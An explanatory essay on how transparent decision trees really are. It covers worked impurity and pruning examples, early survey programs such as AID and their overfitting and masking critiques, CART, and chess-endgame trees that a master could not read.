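# The transparency of decision trees and the risk that experts in other fields accept them unchecked

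## What a decision tree is and in what sense it is transparent

A decision tree is a predictive model that sorts a case by one question after another until it reaches an answer. Trees are common in finance, marketing, engineering and medicine. A person can draw one by hand from the rules an experienced colleague follows, but computer programs build most trees from records of past cases. Such programs became prominent around the 1980s, when computer scientists and statisticians developed them roughly in parallel, according to *Decision trees* (2023), a review from three Belgian universities.

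Decision trees have a reputation for being readable, which most predictive models lack. A tree makes each prediction through a fairly short series of plain tests, and a reader can follow each one. But a model that is easy to read may also be easy to accept. A doctor or geologist who finds the tree sensible may never ask how its builders arrived at it or whether it holds elsewhere. To judge this risk, one first has to know what a tree shows its reader and what it leaves out.

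### Following one patient

In an invented example, a hospital has records of 100 people with a severe infection, 40 of whom died. A tree for predicting death might start with the question of whether the patient's blood oxygen is below 90%. If it isn't, the tree predicts survival. If it is, the next question is whether the patient is older than 70. The tree predicts death for those who are and survival for the rest.

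Anyone can work out a tree's prediction by hand. Suppose a woman of 64 arrives with an oxygen level of 86%. The answer to the first question is yes, so she goes on to the second. The answer to that one is no, so the prediction is that she will survive.

Each question is a node, the first question is the root, and each end point that holds a prediction is a leaf. The depth is the number of questions on the longest path from root to leaf, which is two in this example. A leaf can hold a probability as well as a verdict. If 15 past patients ended at the woman's leaf and 4 of them died, the verdict is "survives", but her estimated risk of death is 4 in 15, or about 27%.

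Nobody needed to know the woman's kidney function, because no question on her path was about it. The textbook *Data Mining with Decision Trees* (Rokach and Maimon, 2014) illustrates this advantage with a tree for patients with a respiratory problem. The first question is about the type of chest pain, and the answer determines whether the physician orders an X-ray or a blood test. Patients have only the tests on their own path, which saves money.

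### How a computer picks the questions

The program begins with all 100 records and a large stock of candidate questions. For a number such as age it can try many different cut-offs. It then needs a score for how well each question separates the patients who died from those who lived, and one common score is the Gini impurity. For a group in which a share *p* of the patients died, the impurity is

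2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is the chance that two patients drawn at random from the group (putting the first one back before drawing the second) had different outcomes. It is 0 when everyone in the group had the same outcome and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when exactly half died. The textbook formula, which covers any number of outcomes, is one minus the sum of the squared shares. With two outcomes that gives 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)², which equals 2*p*(1 − *p*).

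Before any question, 40 of the 100 patients died, so the impurity is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The oxygen question splits them into two groups of 50. In the low-oxygen group 35 died, which gives 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. In the other group 5 died, which gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Each group holds half the patients, so the weighted average is

0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.30.

The question has lowered the impurity from 0.48 to 0.30. If no other candidate lowers it further, the oxygen question becomes the root.

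The program then repeats the search inside each group. For example, the age question might divide the 50 low-oxygen patients into 35 older ones, of whom 31 died, and 15 younger ones, of whom 4 died. Impurity in that branch would then fall from 0.42 to about 0.26. The program stops splitting a group when it is pure or so small that further splits would mean little.

Most programs that build decision trees choose the best next question at each step and never look further ahead. They do this because finding the smallest tree that fits a set of records perfectly is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Rokach and Maimon point out that this shortcut can miss two questions that are useful only in combination. A tree can also overfit, which means it captures chance features of the records, and builders often cut branches back (pruning) to reduce this.

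The finished drawing shows none of this. The oxygen question appears at the root whether it scored much better than the next-best question or only slightly better. The drawing also doesn't show how the hospital chose the 100 patients.

### Three levels of transparency

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of attempts to make AI models understandable to people, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself. They distinguish three levels of transparency, and a decision tree can fall at any of them.

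Simulatable models are at the top, because a person can think through the whole model and work out its prediction unaided. The infection tree easily qualifies. Size matters more here than the type of model, so on this account a neural network with a single unit is simulatable and a simple rule system with too many rules is not.

A decomposable model is too large to follow as a whole, but each input and calculation in it makes sense by itself. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,023 decision nodes and 1,024 leaves, which is more than anyone can keep in mind. The test "older than 70" still means the same in that tree as in a small one.

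The next level down is the model that is only algorithmically transparent, which a person has to analyse mathematically to understand. A tree falls to this level when it grows further and its questions also become complex. For example, instead of testing age, a node might test whether 0.4 times the age, minus 1.2 times the oxygen level, plus three times the logarithm of the white-cell count, exceeds some threshold. Trees that use weighted sums like this are called oblique trees, and programs do build them. The drawing still has branches and leaves, but a doctor looking at a node can no longer tell what it means about the patient.

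The levels are nested, so a simulatable tree is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The boundaries between them are vague. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require a simulatable tree to be "somewhat small" but give no number, perhaps rightly, since the limit would depend on the reader.

The scheme also somewhat blurs the distinction between understanding a whole tree and understanding one of its predictions. *Decision trees* is clearer because it separates four things a person might understand: the full model, some aspect of it (such as which variables matter), a single prediction, and the reasoning process behind a prediction. The tree with 1,024 leaves is too large to understand as a whole, but a single prediction is easy to understand because tracing one patient takes at most ten steps. That may be enough for a doctor with one patient. It isn't enough for the person deciding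 whether the hospital should use the tree at all, because the other 1,023 leaves will apply to other patients.

A tree ensemble is a model that combines the predictions of many trees. In a random forest, the program grows each tree on a different random sample of the records, considers only a random selection of the possible questions at each node, and combines the trees' predictions by voting or averaging. In boosting, the program adds trees one after another so that each improves on the sum of those before it. People build ensembles because single trees tend to predict new cases less accurately than other models do, and ensembles largely correct this weakness.

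According to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, combining trees into an ensemble loses every one of the transparent properties. With 500 trees, the woman of 64 follows 500 paths, through different questions with different cut-offs, and the answer is a tally of where they end, so no single path explains it. Analysts then have to explain the ensemble from outside, for example by fitting a simpler model to its predictions or by ranking the inputs by influence. *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, a study of how readable single trees are, likewise reports a common view that trees and rules are the most comprehensible models and ensembles among the least.

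*Decision trees* rates random forests more favourably, describing them as highly interpretable in two of its four senses, since one can find out which variables matter and understand the kind of reasoning involved. That is a fair point, but knowing that a forest works by voting on threshold questions is not enough to check its answer for the woman of 64. People's comfort with a single tree shouldn't carry over to a model made of hundreds.

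### The evidence that outside experts feel comfortable

In their one sentence on readers outside computing, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write that many applications of decision trees lie in other fields, meaning that "experts from other fields usually feel comfortable interpreting the outputs of these models".

This modest statement concerns only how experts feel about the outputs of trees. It leaves open whether they interpret those outputs correctly or look into how the tree was built. The inference is also a bit quick, because a profession can adopt a tool for reasons other than comfort, such as cost or speed. None of the three works cited in support is a study of how people read trees.

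In their textbook, Rokach and Maimon write that decision trees are self-explanatory, that nobody needs to be a data mining expert to follow one, and that non-professional users can grasp a tree if it has a reasonable number of leaves. But these are assurances from two data mining specialists, who illustrate them with teaching examples, such as the respiratory tree and another for mortgage applications. They also caution that the usual drawing becomes useless once a tree has many nodes, and that comprehensibility is more subjective than accuracy or complexity, which can be measured.

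Another is an engineering paper, *Decision trees for real-time transient stability prediction* (1994), in which Rovnyak, Kretsinger and colleagues used decision trees to predict whether a power grid would remain stable after a fault. They built the trees in advance to run live on a short window of synchronized measurements taken across the grid just after the fault. A 1993 technical report by Rovnyak, Kretsinger and colleagues, with the same title, reports testing on 40,800 faults from 50 randomly generated operating points on the New England 39-bus system, a standard test network. The abstract describes tests of the trees' predictions but mentions no tests of engineers reading the trees. A person would have hardly any time to go through the tree in live use anyway, because the prediction has to arrive moments after a fault.

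The third, from geology, is the most informative. *Assessment of Landslide Susceptibility by Decision Trees* (Nefeslioglu, Sezer and colleagues, 2010) maps landslide risk over 174.8 square kilometres in the west of metropolitan Istanbul. Two of the five authors worked in geological research at Turkey's mineral research directorate, one in a university department of geological engineering, and two in computer engineering. They described about 280,000 map cells, each 25 metres square, by 17 inputs such as slope, altitude and rock formation. They then ran a commercial tree program from Microsoft on 85% of the cells and kept 15% for testing.

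The program puts a linear formula at each leaf of the tree, and one of the formulas in the paper adds up eleven weighted terms. Such a tree is impractical to work through with a pencil, and by the standards of the survey that cites it, the model falls some way short of being simulatable.

The tree separated landslide cells from the others well, with an area under the curve of 0.896, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nefeslioglu and colleagues call this obviously better than an earlier map of the same area, which had classified 76.0% of all cells correctly. But the two figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which map is better. The team also didn't test the tree in another district. Cells held back from the same area don't provide external validation, which means testing a finished model on people or places that played no part in building it.

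Nobody tested how geologists outside the team would read the tree. The team read it themselves and judged it physically plausible. They name two rock units, the Acmalar member of the Danisment formation and the Kirklareli limestone, among the most influential inputs, and find this in good accordance with the field data because, they say, most of the landslides occurred on those rocks. But in their own table the Acmalar member accounts for about 32% of the landslide cells and the limestone for none, which contradicts that claim.

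The ranking may still be right even though the reason given for it is wrong, since knowing that nothing slides on a particular rock helps predict landslides. One mistake in one paper proves little about experts in general, and these researchers weren't deferring to anybody, as the model was their own. Still, it shows how easily people can attach a sensible-sounding explanation to a model's ranking, even when they know the area.

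### From comfort to deference

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues don't make the separate claim that comfort replaces scrutiny. That claim is about deference, which means accepting a model's result on its builders' authority without checking it. Experts can check a tree thoroughly even when they are comfortable with it, and can defer to a model that makes them uncomfortable.

There are decent reasons to expect domain experts (people who know the subject but not the modelling) to defer somewhat to trees. The drawing gives them plenty to look at, all of which they can judge. A lung specialist can say whether low oxygen is a bad sign, but can't see from the drawing whether 100 patients were enough, or whether the cut-off would have been 88% with a slightly different hundred. An expert who finds nothing wrong with the visible part may easily feel they have checked the model. Rokach and Maimon remark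 that users view the learning algorithm as an oracle, and that it is hard to trust an oracle that gives a radically different answer after a slight change in the data. They offer no survey of users, but their long experience with such models gives the remark some weight.

On the other hand, experts can read a tree's questions in their own vocabulary. If a node sends patients with low oxygen to the healthy side, a doctor will notice, whereas the same mistake inside a neural network could stay hidden for years. Nefeslioglu and colleagues, citing a case study of hiring in the high-technology industry, say an advantage of trees is that decision makers can compare them with what they know of the field. In many projects the domain experts also help build the tree, as the geologists did in Istanbul, so they have no outside authority to defer to.

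The second set of reasons seems stronger where experts helped to make the tree. It is weaker where they receive a finished tree from another institution with a good accuracy figure, because other people made the decisions that the experts can't see.

In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) raise a related objection to the habit of calling a model interpretable without saying to whom. They argue that the label presupposes an observer who understands how the model functions, and who usually has both technical knowledge of this kind of model and familiarity with the subject that the data describe. They express the idea as a formula in which explainability is reasoning applied to transparency in a given context. A reader who reasons badly or lacks the background will therefore misunderstand a perfectly open model, or not understand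 it at all.

Their example of the wrong kind comes from a study by Bell and colleagues. People asked to pick out the most important feature from a drawing of a tree tended to choose the one at the root, which is not necessarily correct. Nothing was hidden from them, but they lacked some technical knowledge, and the layout of the drawing suggested an answer.

According to Sokol and Vogt, large trees can still be explained in part, because someone interested in a particular kind of case can ignore most of the tree. A program can extract the few rules that apply, or find the smallest change to the case that would have led to a different leaf. These results are faithful to the tree but describe only part of it, and someone still has to interpret them.

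Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would accept much of this, since their definition of explainable AI begins "Given an audience". They also cite an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities and in 46% when it came as natural frequencies (for example, 4 patients in 15 rather than 27%). But the sentence about experts from other fields treats those experts as one audience. A geologist has the subject knowledge that Sokol and Vogt require but may have none of the technical knowledge needed to ask about overfitting or external validation.

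Medical researchers still make the older case for trees. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity*, reviewed 22 studies, with 1,114 participants in all, of AI for a disorder of muscle control that often follows a stroke. They argue that good performance does not require a black box, meaning a model whose workings nobody can readily follow. Models that are interpretable by design, which they take to include decision trees, were 74% to 96% accurate, compared with 87% to 95% for black boxes. They reason that health workers can't easily scrutinise an opaque output, so may misread it and choose the wrong treatment. They also cite work by Rosenbacke and colleagues in which explainable AI raised clinicians' trust. That finding doesn't show whether the clinicians checked the model, because trust would rise if they had examined it and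 found it sound, but also if they had decided they didn't need to examine it.

The accuracy comparison is less reliable than it looks from the two ranges. Cao and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they warn that the studies differ too much for direct comparison. The 74% at the bottom of the interpretable range comes from a 1998 study that used decision trees alongside another simple method, so the high scores in that range belong to other kinds of model. All 22 studies were at high risk of bias, most were small, and none included external validation. Sensor placement and the way a therapist moves the limb can vary between clinics, and a clinician can't tell from the branches of a tree from one clinic whether its cut-offs will work in another.

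## Survey research, 1963 to 1984: trees that found patterns in noise

The question of whether a decision tree holds up on new data is as old as the programs that grow trees. James Morgan and John Sonquist of the University of Michigan described one of the earliest, the Automatic Interaction Detector (AID), in 1963, about two decades before such programs became prominent. They built it to analyse surveys. Within ten years, critics had shown that it could find spurious patterns and hide real ones.

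### What AID offered survey researchers

Morgan and Sonquist (1963) argued in *Problems in the Analysis of Survey Data, and a Proposal* that analysts could handle most problems of survey data reasonably well, except for interactions. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The usual methods assumed additivity, meaning that each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the others.

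Survival on the Titanic shows how that assumption can fail. De Ville (2013), in a review also called *Decision trees*, gives a tree for 1,309 of the passengers. Of the women over about 31, 83% survived, compared with 68% of the other female passengers. Among males, 58% of the boys under about 10 survived, but only 17% of the others. Being older therefore went with better odds of survival for females and much worse odds for males. A simple additive model has to give age the same effect for both sexes, whereas a tree can split on age separately on each branch.

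As Loh (2014), in *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*, describes it, AID searches in much the same way as the program that grew the infection tree, except that the outcome is a number, such as hourly pay. AID measures the error in a group by taking the distance between each person's pay and the group's average, squaring it, and adding up the squares. Splitting the group in two reduces this error by

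*n*₁*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂) × (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two new groups and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their averages. A split therefore scores well if it produces two large groups with very different averages. AID stops when the best remaining split would reduce the error by less than a preset share of the original total. Each leaf predicts its group's average.

Morgan, Solenberger and Nagara, in *History and Future of Binary Segmentation Programs*, give an example from Search, the successor to AID, that anybody who has filled in a survey can follow. It analyzes the hourly earnings of 5,235 heads of American families in the 1980s. The first split separates people with a college degree, who averaged $19.48, from those without one, who averaged $10.81. Nine splits produce ten final groups. The lowest-paid are single people without a degree, at $8.55, and the highest-paid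 are married male graduates aged 40 or over, at $28.04.

The early results looked impressive too. According to de Ville, Morgan and Sonquist grew a tree with 21 groups that accounted for two-thirds of the variance in the outcome, while a regression with 30 terms, some of them interactions, accounted for only 36%. (Regression fits an equation the analyst chose beforehand.) De Ville mentions no test on fresh data, though, and a method that searches a dataset more freely will nearly always fit that dataset more closely.

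In a note on *Search*, the University of Michigan's later version of AID, the program's makers recall building AID in rebellion against the restrictive assumptions of conventional methods. They say it did what researchers had long done by hand, but with a strategy that was fixed in advance and that others could reproduce. This was a real improvement on trying one table after another and publishing the best.

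The National Science Foundation paid for the program's development, and Morgan and two colleagues used it heavily for their book *Productive Americans* (1966). Market researchers also used it. Roscoe, who worked at the telephone company AT&T, and Sheth compared two versions of AID with regression for predicting how much consumers would spend on long-distance calls. Sweden's national statistics office (SCB) had the program by 1980 and wrote a guide for its users. SCB (1980) warned readers that they would probably find it easier to understand how the method works than how to interpret and use the results, and urged them not to neglect interpretation and use.

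### Einhorn's charge of alchemy

Loh writes that AID at first attracted little interest among statisticians, perhaps because it was so new, and some who did look at it were alarmed.

In 1972 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn tried AID on simulated data and showed that it could severely overfit. In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule that generates the data, so any pattern the program finds that isn't in the rule is false. In a real survey nobody knows the rule, so researchers can mistake a false pattern for a real one.

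Einhorn counted AID among several "alchemical" methods, as Marshall (2001) recounts in *The use of classification and regression trees in clinical epidemiology*. He reasoned that AID imposes no specific functional form and so may "make sense out of noise". A functional form is the shape of relationship that an analyst assumes beforehand, for example that pay rises by a fixed amount with each year of schooling. Random data will seldom fit a particular equation well, but AID can take whatever shape the data happen to have, including one that arose by chance.

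Three years later, Bishop and colleagues made the related complaint that AID ignored sampling variability. A survey reaches only some of the population, so a different sample would have given somewhat different averages.

### Why a wide search finds false patterns

*False discovery*, a textbook chapter, uses a modern teaching exercise to show how easily this can happen in business. In the exercise, a company has 100 measures of each customer's activity and wants to know who will buy each of ten products. All the data are random numbers, so no measure is related to any purchase. On average, about 16% of customers buy a given product, and management hopes to find groups who are much more likely to. An analyst therefore trains one tree model for each product.

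Some simple arithmetic shows what a program like AID will do with such data. Suppose 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions compete to split a sample of *N* people, and none of them has any bearing on the outcome. A question picked in advance would still reduce the error slightly, by about 1/*N* of the total on average, because two random groups never have exactly the same average. But the program doesn't pick in advance. It tries all 100 and keeps the best, which will typically reduce the error by about 7/*N*. (The reduction from one useless question roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and the largest of 100 such draws is typically about 7.3.)

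With 200 people, the best useless question appears to explain nearly 4% of the variance. The program then searches again inside each group, and after five such splits the tree appears to explain about 18%, though it would explain none of the variance among new people. With 5,000 people, the best useless question appears to explain only about 0.15%, so false splits are much weaker in large samples.

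The stopping rule is meant to keep them out. By default, Search rejects any split that reduces the error by less than 0.8% of the original total. By the arithmetic above, the best of 100 useless questions would typically pass that rule in any sample smaller than about 900. Morgan and colleagues say their approach is for samples of 1,000 or more, which seems about right. In a small market survey with a long questionnaire, the rule would often let useless questions through.

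Variables that allow more splits are also more likely to be chosen by chance. Loh explains that a numerical variable with *n* different values allows *n* − 1 splits, while a variable with *m* unordered categories, such as region or occupation, allows 2^(*m*−1) − 1. Age in ten ordered bands allows 9 splits, but ten unordered regions allow 511. If neither is related to the outcome, region is still more likely to end up in the tree. A reader who sees it there will look for a reason why region matters, and can probably think of one.

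### How the makers of AID answered

Morgan's later writings deal with much of this criticism, though without naming Einhorn. Morgan and colleagues deny that the method is "mindless ransacking", because the user must specify the variables and the procedure in advance. They concede that the last few splits may easily be idiosyncratic unless the user holds back part of the sample for testing, but call the first splits "extremely reliable".

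The program Search can stop when the probability that a split is pure chance rises above a chosen level, such as 5%. The University of Michigan's *Search User Guide* also acknowledges that the program clearly understates this probability, because it has already tried many splits. But the guide rejects the standard correction, which multiplies the probability by the number of attempts, because the attempts aren't independent. This is fair for neighbouring cut-offs of one variable, since "over 40" and "over 41" divide people almost identically. The argument is weaker when the variables are different. With 30 unrelated variables and a 5% risk on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

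The reply is reasonable on the whole and gives users the right advice, but the makers didn't always follow it. Below their earnings tree, Morgan and colleagues list its implications: college graduates need to move to a different state, and everyone else needs to be in or near a large city. These implications come from the last two of the nine splits, the kind they warn about in the same article, and they report no test of them on held-back cases.

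The advice also covers far more people than the evidence does. The split on moving applies only to married male graduates in their thirties, who make up 329 of the 1,049 graduates. Those living outside the state where they grew up earned $25.30 an hour, and the others earned $16.86. The split on cities applies only to married men of 35 or over with some education beyond high school, who make up 412 of the 4,186 people without a degree. Both gaps may be real, but they wouldn't show that moving raises anyone's pay, because people may well move when they already have a better offer. The inventor of the method made these mistakes in reading a tree, so newcomers can make them too.

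### The variable that disappears

AID could also leave out relevant variables. In 1973 Doyle pointed out that when two or more variables are highly correlated, at most one of them may appear in the tree. This is called masking, and Loh says it can lead to spurious conclusions about which variables matter.

Suppose that nearly all graduates have professional jobs and few other people do. Education reduces the error in predicting pay by 20.1% and job type reduces it by 20.0%, so the program splits on education. Job type can then hardly divide either group any further, so it never appears in the tree. A reader concludes that education matters and job type doesn't, although the two predict pay almost equally well and a slightly different sample might have led the program to choose job type instead.

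Doyle also objected that AID doesn't work out net effects, meaning the difference a factor makes when the others stay the same. Social researchers often need net effects because they want to know what would happen if something were changed. A government that relied on the pay tree might spend money on colleges when the jobs had raised people's pay.

Morgan and colleagues reply that a second correlated variable often still has some effect after the program has split on the first. That is true when the correlation is moderate, but Doyle's point was about high correlation. The manual comes close to recommending the mistake when it describes a variable whose influence disappears after a few splits and says this implies that, given other things, the variable does not really affect the outcome. In the example above, a reader who followed that reasoning would dismiss job type even if it were the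 true cause.

Search can print a table of how well the rejected splits performed, where job type would rank just behind education. A careful analyst could therefore catch the problem, which someone who sees only the finished tree would miss.

### CART: grow first, then prune

In 1984 Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published a method called Classification and Regression Trees (CART), which did much to revive interest in trees. CART searches for splits greedily, as AID does, but decides the size of the tree differently.

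AID's stopping rule has to judge each split before seeing what comes after it. A strict rule may reject a weak split that would have led to a very useful one, and a lenient rule lets in noise. CART avoids the dilemma by growing a deliberately large tree and then cutting it back. (Ross Quinlan, working in machine learning, developed other ways of simplifying trees.) To decide what to cut, CART looks for the tree *T* that minimises

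*R*(*T*) + *a*|*T*|,

where *R*(*T*) is the tree's error on the data used to grow it, |*T*| is its number of leaves and *a* is the price of a leaf. If leaves are free, the largest tree can't lose, because extra splits never increase the error on the data that produced them. With a price on leaves, a branch has to reduce the error by enough to pay for itself.

Suppose a tree with 10 leaves has an error of 12%, and a pruned version with 3 leaves has an error of 15%. With a penalty of *a* for each leaf, their totals are 0.12 + 10*a* and 0.15 + 3*a*. These are equal when 7*a* = 0.03, so *a* is about 0.0043. If *a* is 0.002, the larger tree has the lower total, 0.140 compared with 0.156. If *a* is 0.01, the smaller tree has the lower total, 0.18 compared with 0.22.

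The program looks for the weakest link, the branch that reduces the error least for each extra leaf, rather than comparing every possible pruned tree. For example, a branch with four leaves might make 10 errors per 1,000 records, where a single leaf would make 16. Replacing the branch with that leaf adds 0.006 to the error and saves three leaves, so the branch is worth keeping only while the penalty per leaf is below 0.002. As the penalty rises from zero, the program cuts one weakest link after another, producing a series of ever smaller trees that ends with the root alone.

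CART sets the penalty for tree size by cross-validation. The program divides the records into, say, ten parts. It sets one part aside, grows a large tree on the other nine, prunes it using each of several penalties and counts the errors that each pruned tree makes on the part set aside. It repeats this until every part has been set aside once, and adds up the errors for each penalty. Then it prunes the tree grown on all the records, using the penalty that gave the fewest errors.

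In the example, trees pruned with a penalty of 0.002 per leaf might have an error of 21% on the records set aside, while those pruned with a penalty of 0.01 have 18%. CART would then choose the tree with 3 leaves, even though the one with 10 fits the original data better. On pure noise, CART will often prune the tree back to its root, leaving no splits, which is the correct result in a test like Einhorn's.

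This is a very good but incomplete remedy for overfitting. Tree programs can still keep unnecessary branches after pruning, and they tend to keep more in larger data sets. Cross-validation also tests a tree only on people from the same survey, so it isn't external validation.

CART helps with masking too. For each split it can find surrogates, which are splits on other variables that divide people in nearly the same way. It uses them when a person's answer is missing and to score how important each variable is. Job type would be an excellent surrogate for education and would get a high score even though it isn't in the tree. But the scores aren't in the drawing, so a reader has to look them up, and Loh adds that they have their own biases.

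CART also kept AID's bias towards variables that allow many splits, a weakness its inventors noted. Loh's *A Brief History of Classification and Regression Trees* illustrates the problem with data on 428 cars, where the task is to predict which wheels the engine drives. One variable, the make of car, has 38 values and so allows about 137 billion splits. A standard version of CART took 22 hours of computing and put make at the root. Loh's program, which corrects for the bias, took a quarter of a second and put the type of car there.

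Programs without this bias have existed since the 1990s. But in a 2014 comment that Loh reproduces, the statistician Carolin Strobl wrote that she still came across many publications that used biased programs. She wondered whether the researchers thought the bias was unimportant or were willingly ignoring decades of research. This is one specialist's impression, but it suggests that many people who use trees don't look closely at how the program picks its questions.

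Trees' reputation for openness grew despite these criticisms. *Decision Trees, Random Forests, and the Genealogy of the Black Box* (2023), a history of the method, dates their rise as "paragons of interpretable algorithms" to the late 1980s and 1990s, well after Einhorn and Doyle had published their objections. Neither problem is visible in a finished tree. A branch that came from noise is worded as plainly as a sound one, and the drawing doesn't show whether anybody tested the tree on people the program hadn't seen.

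## Chess endgames: correct trees that experts could not read

Einhorn knew the true rule behind the data he gave AID. Chess endgames, the last phase of a game when few pieces remain, offer researchers the same advantage with a real problem, because a computer can work out the correct result of every position. A tree for an endgame can therefore be right in every case, and if an expert still can't understand it, noise in the data isn't the reason. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Donald Michie, a professor of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, and researchers around him worked with such trees and found some of them unreadable.

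### Why endgames make a clean test

The computer starts from positions whose result is already known, such as checkmate, and works backwards. If White is to move, the position is won for White if at least one move leads to a won position. If Black is to move, it is won for White only if every legal move does. After enough rounds, the computer has a table of every position that White can win. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes doing this for endings with a few million positions, in which even chess masters struggle. A researcher can then check a tree's answer against the table for every position, which no hospital can do for its future patients.

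The table can be wrong too. Shapiro's Edinburgh thesis, *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983), describes one that counted a stalemate as a win for White. In a stalemate the player to move isn't in check but has no legal move, and the game is a draw. The builders had assumed that White could always avoid the draw by turning a pawn into a rook instead of a queen. Shapiro found the mistake when he compared the table with rules he had built separately from experts' examples.

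### ID3 and the rook against the knight

In 1978 Michie asked a graduate class at Stanford to produce a program for the endgame of king and rook against king and knight. It had to recognise positions in which, whatever the knight's side plays, the rook's side can capture the knight or give checkmate on the next move. Quinlan, who was visiting from Sydney, tried the exercise, and his solution grew into a program called ID3.

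ID3 picks one question at a time, as the infection program did, but it scores questions with a measure from information theory instead of the Gini impurity. To handle large files, it grows its first tree from a small subset of cases and then looks through the rest for cases that the tree gets wrong. It adds some of these exceptions to the subset and grows a new tree to replace the old one. A hard problem may take about 20 rounds. If no exceptions remain, the tree is correct for every case in the file.

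Quinlan then went one move deeper. The rook's side moves first, and the program must decide whether that side has a move that wins the knight or gives checkmate whatever the reply. Masters can take half a minute to judge such a position and occasionally get it wrong. Quinlan described the positions with 49 attributes and trained ID3 on 715 cases. The resulting tree had 177 nodes, of which 84 were tests and the rest leaves. ID3 grew the tree in 34 seconds, while Quinlan needed months to write the best rival program by hand. The tree also ran five times faster than that program. Michie acknowledges that the 34 seconds exclude the human work of devising the attributes.

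The chess master who looked at this tree could make no sense of it; Michie calls it "just a total blackout". Yet Michie (1982) had described patterns from this same ending as straightforward for masters to recognise, so ignorance of the subject wasn't the problem. The master could presumably also have traced a single position through the tree, but the tree followed no line of thought that a chess player would recognise.

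A much smaller tree from the same series of problems shows one way this can happen. Gaines's *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* reproduces a tree based on seven attributes: three yes-or-no questions and four distances coded 1, 2 or 3. These allow 3⁴ × 2³ = 648 combinations, and the file contains 647 of them. ID3's tree for them has 20 leaves.

All 20 leaves can be reduced to a short rule. The knight's side is safe unless the rook, the knight and the black king stand in line, the rook bears on both, and two other conditions hold. First, the knight must be far from its own king or next to the white king. Second, the rook must be away from the black king or have the white king beside it. A chess player will see why the second condition is needed, since the black king could otherwise take the rook.

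A tree handles "either A or B" badly. It has to test A, then test B wherever A fails, and then repeat the rest of its tests on each branch where one of the two holds. In Gaines's example, the distance between the rook and the black king appears in three separate places. In a tree with 84 tests, such repetition could easily hide an idea that the master knew well, though Michie doesn't say whether this was the cause.

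### How good the evidence was

Michie's story is about one chess master, whom he doesn't name. He doesn't say how long the master looked at the tree or what they had to do with it, and he describes no formal test. He adds that his laboratory repeatedly confirmed the effect with other chess material, and that industrial associates encountered it in process control and in finding faults on circuit boards, but he gives no numbers for any of these. By 1991, Quinlan was writing of "human chess experts" instead of one master, in a passage that Gaines quotes.

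A proper test would have been hard to arrange with the best players. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, asked thirteen grandmasters to comment on a long winning line in another ending, king and two bishops against king and queen. The task was to divide the line into phases, which is different from reading a tree. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public.

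The blackout is still believable, mainly because the people who reported it had good reason to report a success instead. Michie's laboratory was developing ID3 and had produced a commercial version. One competent reader's failure is also enough to show that an expert may be unable to understand a correct tree. It doesn't show how large a tree must be before this happens, or how many other experts would have understood more. Controlled experiments on tree size came later.

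Size can't be the whole explanation. Beal's 1977 program for king and pawn against king had only 48 rules and was correct and very fast, but Shapiro calls it completely opaque to human inspection.

### Whether an unreadable tree is knowledge

Michie held that a description counts as knowledge only if it is correct, a computer can run it efficiently, and a person can absorb and use it. Quinlan agreed, writing in the abstract of *Simplifying Decision Trees* (1986) that it is questionable whether such opaque structures are knowledge, "no matter how well they function". Shapiro defined the human requirement more exactly, calling a description "brain-compatible" if a person can understand it and can also check it by applying it mentally to any example. A description that can be checked this way is close to what Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later called simulatable. Understanding requires more,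 because someone can work through every step of a procedure without seeing why it gives the right answer.

One could argue that this is only a quarrel about a word, since a chess program needs nothing from the tree except its classification of the positions. Michie partly conceded this, because he accepted a black box in some applications. He was mainly concerned about places like the control room of a nuclear power station, where he thought software was already more opaque than was safe.

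Experts could not read the chess trees, but this did little harm because anyone could check them against the table of correct answers for a solved endgame. A power station has no such table for everything that might go wrong, so reading the tree is one of the few checks available.

Shapiro's more practical worry was that professionals would refuse to use a system they couldn't follow, even if they knew it outperformed them, or would use it and overrule it at the wrong moment. His example, taken from the chess master and researcher Danny Kopec, is a steel mill at Hoogovens where productivity dropped abruptly in 1975. An 18-month study found that the operators didn't fully understand the theory behind a newly installed control system. They left it alone and stepped in only when things were clearly going wrong, which was too late. They may not have trusted the system at all, but the effect was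 much like deference, because until then nobody questioned its decisions.

Michie also describes an expert who adopted a machine's rules for good reasons. The plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen helped write rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases, and they were right for 83% of 376 new cases. A program that had learned its rules from 307 other cases got only one of the 376 wrong. Jacobsen improved his own rules until they reached 93%, then gave up and took the program's rules as his reference. He could read these rules, which were lists rather than a tree, and see how they performed on cases the program had not learned from. Gaines remarks that few others have repeated this success.

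### Dividing the problem into named parts

Shapiro's remedy, which he called structured induction, was to have people divide the problem before the program starts. An expert lists the few considerations that decide the main question. Any that a programmer can code directly become attributes, and any that are too complicated for that become sub-problems with their own lists. ID3 then grows a small tree for each sub-problem, starting with the lowest, and each finished tree serves as a single question in the tree above it.

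Shapiro's main test was an endgame in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, against a king and rook. With White to move, White wins 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions. Shapiro knew of no written rules for identifying the winning positions, and the chess masters he consulted doubted that anyone could write them unaided.

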